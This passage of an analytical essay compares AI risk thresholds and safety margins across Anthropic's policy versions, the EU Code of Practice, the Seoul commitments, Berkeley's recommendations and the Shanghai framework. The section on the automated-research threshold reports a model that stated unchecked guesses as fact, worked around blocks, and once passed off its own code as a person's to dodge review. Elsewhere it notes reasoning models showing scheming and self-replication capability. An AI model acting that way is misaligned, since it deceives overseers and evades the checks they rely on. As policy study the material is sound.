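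Some thresholds don't have this bias, however. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 without proof because it had no compelling evidence that the model was safer. The 2025 rule also put the burden on showing that a model was safer. If Anthropic had applied that rule to CB-2, it would have struggled to clear a model that it placed near the threshold. Under version 3, the only test is whether Anthropic believes a model has crossed the threshold.

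### Warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2

The same critic proposed keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Each level would be tied to progress on one bottleneck, measured, for example, by how much faster people finish a task with the model or how often they have to correct it. The company would commit in advance to which results trigger stronger safeguards. Evidence about part of the process would then count in favour of acting, and the company would have to justify doing nothing.

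The main advantage of a warning level would be to make the classifiers a requirement. Anthropic chose to add them to Fable 5, and its policy lets it weaken them later if it reports the change and tries to avoid a significant lasting increase in risk. A warning level would also separate partial progress from full capability more directly than Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, which differ from its main thresholds in the severity of the harm.

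That progress is hard to measure because the speed-up depends on the task. In the crop disease exercise, 16 hours with Mythos 5 replaced an estimated 72.5 working days, a speed-up of about 36 times. In the November tests that thezvi quotes, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with Mythos 5.2. If those teams also had 16 hours, the speed-up was about 7.5 times. In that case, a warning level set at a tenfold speed-up of expert work would have caught the June model but missed its more capable successor, which was tested on different tasks.

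A company could avoid this by keeping the same task, but models would eventually do too well on it for the result to mean much. It could also set triggers for several tasks and agree beforehand how to replace them. That would be more work, and Anthropic's yellow lines showed that a developer can move a warning level as its models approach it. The critic admitted to lacking the expertise to set the levels, and each level would also need specific safeguards. Even so, outsiders would learn more from a rough trigger chosen in advance than from another finding that a model is near the threshold.

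### The moving threshold for AI research

The threshold for automated research has changed even more. The table gives its definition in each version.

| Version | When the threshold is crossed |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress |
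| 3.4 (July) | As in April, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much |

The February definition is close to the 1,000-fold yearly rise in effective compute that Anthropic used in 2024, since two years at the 2018–2024 average come to about 1,200-fold. But in 2024 a model could also cross the threshold by matching one entry-level researcher, and now it has to be able to replace the entire research staff. Anthropic kept something like the lower level in its misalignment threshold, which it describes as similar in spirit to the old one for entry-level research and believes several past models would meet.

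Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth, or two years' growth in one. Researchers could become twice as productive without progress speeding up that much.

The July change raised the threshold again. Suppose progress without AI's help would now be 10 points a year on some index, down from a sustained best of 15, and AI raises it to 20. In April that would have counted as doubling, but in July the pace would have to reach 30, twice the earlier best. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is for runaway self-improvement, and that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may simply continue. This makes sense for judging how much time people have to prepare, but less sense for judging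 how much the company depends on AI in its research, which could be very high while the overall pace stays the same.

In June, Anthropic based its decision on daily use of Mythos 5 and on how fast its models were improving. The new model scored above the historical trend by about as much as the previous one, so progress didn't seem to be accelerating further. The company also examined 886 everyday uses and found 41 in which the model had stated an unchecked guess as fact, and nine in which it had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those nine, it tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. These failures are good reasons not to replace staff with the model, but they are little help in estimating how much faster staff work with it. Anthropic has not published its internal measures of that speed-up.

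By September, Anthropic had reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the figure among criticisms of the company. That month, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 system card that its measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also made people 1.5 times as fast at the rest, research would go about twice as fast. The 26 percent figure is therefore not enough to determine whether research has doubled in speed without a measure of how much Claude helps with the other 74 percent. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

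According to thezvi, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, very close to the threshold, and potentially by as much as 3. The estimate was for a later internal model, but thezvi thought that model similar enough to Mythos 5.2 to make Anthropic's confident "not crossed" indefensible. This objection is strong under the April wording if research speed is a fair proxy for progress. Under the July wording, even a true factor of 2 might not cross the threshold. Still, because the factor could be as high as 3, the estimate can't rule out a crossing under either wording.

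### What depends on the research threshold

Two requirements also do not apply to a model just below this threshold. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions. Its promises to delay development when it has a clear lead, or when all its competitors have strong safeguards, apply only to models past the threshold.

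External review can find problems below the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its argument that the risk was very low. That version of the review already allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an external review, but it didn't do so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

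Anthropic has stated in its policy since February that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. It reworded the main threshold in April and July without adding any of these. On METR's estimate, a lower threshold of 1.5 times the normal pace would probably have applied by November. The share of research that Claude leads might be easier to track, but Anthropic would first have to show that it reflects real acceleration.

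Anthropic has taken some of the steps that such a level might require. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October it met, nearly three months early, its goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as its bug bounty participants do. In November it postponed training its next flagship model until January 2027 to improve the security of the weights and its alignment standards. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Anthropic also barred the use of a new frontier model to build stronger ones during the first 14 days after training, except for safety research, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*.

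These measures probably reduce the risk from models below the threshold, but no threshold required them, so Anthropic can drop them when it chooses. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company said in a stock market filing that it might soon reach the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't always recognized significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. A model could therefore pass through the range just below the research threshold and cross it before Anthropic knew.

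## Safety margins in the EU code of practice and other public guidance

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their own thresholds and can change them. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have also had legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. Developers that follow the chapter must include a safety margin whenever they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable.

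The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning large-scale risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the leading models. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, in a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

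### Tiers and acceptance criteria

Developers must define risk tiers for four dangers: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and describe capabilities, though a developer can add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model under assessment, so a developer whose model reaches the top tier must define a higher one. Developers must also outline in advance which safeguards each tier will require. In 2025, OpenAI had not outlined the safeguards for its Critical level.

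The developer must justify why its tiers keep both individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Considering the overall risk improves on inability arguments, which cover one domain at a time. But the chapter doesn't define "acceptable". Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough, so the chapter doesn't supply the numerical tolerance that company frameworks lack.

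Developers choose how much risk to accept, but must choose in advance. They can still update their frameworks later, as long as they explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, within five business days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore only partly right to argue that choosing in advance stops developers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Anthropic redefined its CB-2 threshold two weeks before releasing Mythos 5. The chapter would make such a change visible to the AI Office, but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

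### What the margin must cover

The safety margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers didn't get the model's best performance or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- The safeguards may fail because someone gets round them or switches them off, or because the model subverts them.

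The developer sets the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. Before release, it normally sends the AI Office a report that describes the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The public may get only a summary, so the AI Office is much better placed than outsiders to challenge a thin margin.

The chapter does give developers some reason to test well. If a company's earlier tests missed dangerous abilities, it should leave a wider safety margin next time. A company that can't find a qualified external evaluator must also account for the extra uncertainty.

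All three uncertainties concern errors and later changes, so the margin mainly protects against overshoot. It lowers gap risk only as a side effect. A developer that could measure its models and safeguards very accurately could justify a very small margin, and a model just below a tier could then pose nearly all the risk the developer considers acceptable.

### What a model below every tier still owes

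Even if a model is below every tier, its developer must do a full risk assessment before release, usually with external testing, and then monitor the model and report serious incidents. The developer must also protect the weights against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It can phase in these protections as the model becomes more capable, but they don't depend on the model reaching a tier. In the company frameworks, by contrast, much of the stronger security starts at a threshold.

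The security requirement exempts only models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing them. Another developer could therefore remove the requirement for a company's model by publishing the weights of a stronger one, even if the company's model was just below a biological tier.

The chapter less clearly requires safeguards against misuse for models below a developer's lowest tier. Developers must implement "appropriate" safeguards throughout a model's life, and the chapter defines appropriate as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which here is keeping risk acceptable. A developer that considers everything below its lowest tier acceptable, as Google DeepMind does, could therefore argue that such models need no classifiers or similar protections, even after it adds a margin.

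A developer must also act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risk will soon be unacceptable. This may be the most useful rule for a model just below a tier, because better tools or prompting could be enough to move it into that tier. However, the chapter doesn't define "soon".

Developers can skip external testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risk is unacceptable. Claude Sonnet 4 could qualify as a reference, although some of its test scores were too high to rule out ASL-3. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The exemption could therefore preserve an existing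 gap but shouldn't widen it much.

### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was not on the list, and had announced in 2025 that it wouldn't sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

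The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has said that, for signatories, it will concentrate on whether they follow the Code. A signatory could therefore have to defend the size of its margin to a regulator, which no company had to do under its own framework.

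The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests, one on security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other on copyright and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

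In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the rules. If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Mondaq's list of subjects doesn't include the size of safety margins, though external evaluations and monitoring affect how large a margin should be.

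### The Seoul commitments

The UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* in May 2024, and more companies had joined the original 16 by February 2025. The text (reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents) commits companies to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It also commits them to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach".

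To do this, a company needs tests that show how far a model is from the threshold. Pass-or-fail tests, such as the simulated cyberattacks that Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro, often can't show this.

The companies also promised to explain how they would keep risks within their thresholds. But the clause on how close a model is to a threshold requires only monitoring. It doesn't specify a distance at which a company must add safeguards, so a company could record that its model is very close to a threshold and release it unchanged.

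### Berkeley's proposal to act at "substantial" risk

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold itself to about the level of "substantial" risk, before risk becomes "severe". As an example, they suggest a threshold halfway to human expert level, especially for models whose developers plan to publish the weights.

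Their two main reasons are that tests can miss what a model is able to do, and that users can defeat nearly all safeguards with jailbreaks or further training. Because safeguards can be defeated, they think some thresholds should ignore them and measure only what the model can do. They also think it may make sense to act earlier on CBRN weapons than on cyberattacks, because new physical defences take longer to develop than software fixes.

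"Halfway" depends on the starting point. If novices score 20 percent on a test and experts score 60 percent, the halfway mark is 40 percent. If the developer ignores the novice score and halves the expert score, it is 30 percent. "Substantial" is also vague, because Raman and colleagues define it as "something greater than detectable", which could be far below severe or close to it.

Raman and colleagues give more precise advice on uncertain test results. A developer can compare the threshold with either the average measured uplift or the upper end of the confidence interval. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, the estimated uplift was 1.42 and the upper end was 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling, the average would be below it but the upper end would be above it. Raman and colleagues recommend testing more people when the interval includes the threshold. If the estimate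 stayed at 1.42, a trial would need roughly 490 participants, instead of 153, to bring the upper end below 2.

This rule makes the margin depend on the quality of the evidence. A developer with a small, noisy trial has to stay further below the threshold than one that pays for a better trial. The EU chapter allows this approach but doesn't require it.

### Yellow lines in the Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a risk management framework for developers in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the framework's three levels of risk, with a yellow line as an early warning and a red line where risk becomes unacceptable. The biological red line concerns making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

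| Zone | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Risk considered manageable under current conditions of use |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Enhanced monitoring and controlled deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Possible limits on further development or public release |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which the laboratory itself applied the framework, placed every model tested in the green or yellow zone. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but several reasoning models entered the yellow zone for self-replication or for strategic deception and scheming.

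A yellow line is more useful than an alert that leads only to more tests, because the yellow zone has its own safeguards. This zone resembles the middle tier in the earlier worked example. The line also creates a new gap just below it. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an earlier roadmap that also proposed yellow lines, would require only basic testing and evaluation for models below them. The risk in that gap should be smaller if developers place the yellow line well below the red one.

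### One model under all four

Suppose a developer sets its biological threshold at the point where a novice using the model plans as well as a specialist. Its new model closes 90 percent of the gap between a novice's usual performance and a specialist's. The model refuses dangerous requests but has no special classifiers, and the developer wants to release it publicly without publishing the weights.

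| Guidance | What the developer must do | Release without new safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Assess the model with a safety margin, justify the result to the AI Office and secure the weights | Depends on the margin |
| Seoul commitments | Monitor how close the model is to the threshold | Yes |
| Berkeley recommendations | Treat the model as past the threshold, which is at 50 percent | No |
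| Shanghai framework | Monitor the model more closely and control its deployment | No, if the yellow line is below 90 percent |

Under the EU code, the developer's assumptions determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Suppose a model scores 90 percent of a capability threshold in testing. If the developer assumes that the tests captured only nine tenths of the model's ability, and that the model will improve by another tenth before the next assessment, it has to treat the model as being at 110 percent of the threshold and add safeguards. If it allows only 3 percent for each, the model comes out at about 96 percent and can be released without them. Both margins could look reasonable on paper, so a great deal depends on whether the AI Office examines them.

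A model at 45 percent would also be below the Berkeley threshold. Raman and colleagues would still want the developer to investigate a small gain in capability and invest in safeguards before the gain became substantial.

### The cost of acting early

The main objection to all of these margins is that they burden models that turn out to be harmless, and some evidence supports it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the expert average on the virology test with images, so a halfway rule based on this test would have covered both it and Sonnet 4. Yet the laboratory trial, which included Sonnet 4 and stronger models, found no clear benefit for novices. The trial was too small to rule out a worrying uplift, but the safeguards might well have prevented very little harm.

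Whether the burden is worthwhile depends partly on the number of false alarms, meaning models that trigger the extra safeguards but aren't dangerous. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million per model, and only one in ten of the models that trigger them is dangerous. Developers then spend $200 million for each dangerous model they catch. That is worthwhile if the safeguards lower the dangerous model's chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.02 percentage points. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the reduction would have to be at least 0.2 percentage points. An early trigger with many false alarms can therefore be justified for the worst biological risks but wasteful for smaller ones.

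What a developer does when a model crosses a threshold also matters. Halting development over every small gain would be very expensive. Raman and colleagues warn against thresholds so low that any detectable gain counts as intolerable, because they don't want to discourage developers from running sensitive tests. They also say that crossing a threshold needn't always halt development, and may instead call for stronger risk management. The EU chapter likewise scales scrutiny to the risk, and encourages safeguards that reduce biological risks without blocking useful medical research.

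Monitoring and access limits are much easier to reverse than a catastrophe. A developer can lift them from any model it hosts itself if further tests show they aren't needed, and Anthropic kept that option for Opus 4. The cost objection is therefore fairly weak against this kind of early response.

The objection is stronger for open-weight models, since a developer can't monitor copies that other people run. Acting early may then mean withholding the weights, which would deprive researchers and small companies of a model that might have been safe. But the case for a wide margin is also strongest for these models, because a developer that publishes the weights of a model just below a threshold can't take them back if its tests were wrong. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a separate framework for such models in November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management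 Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).
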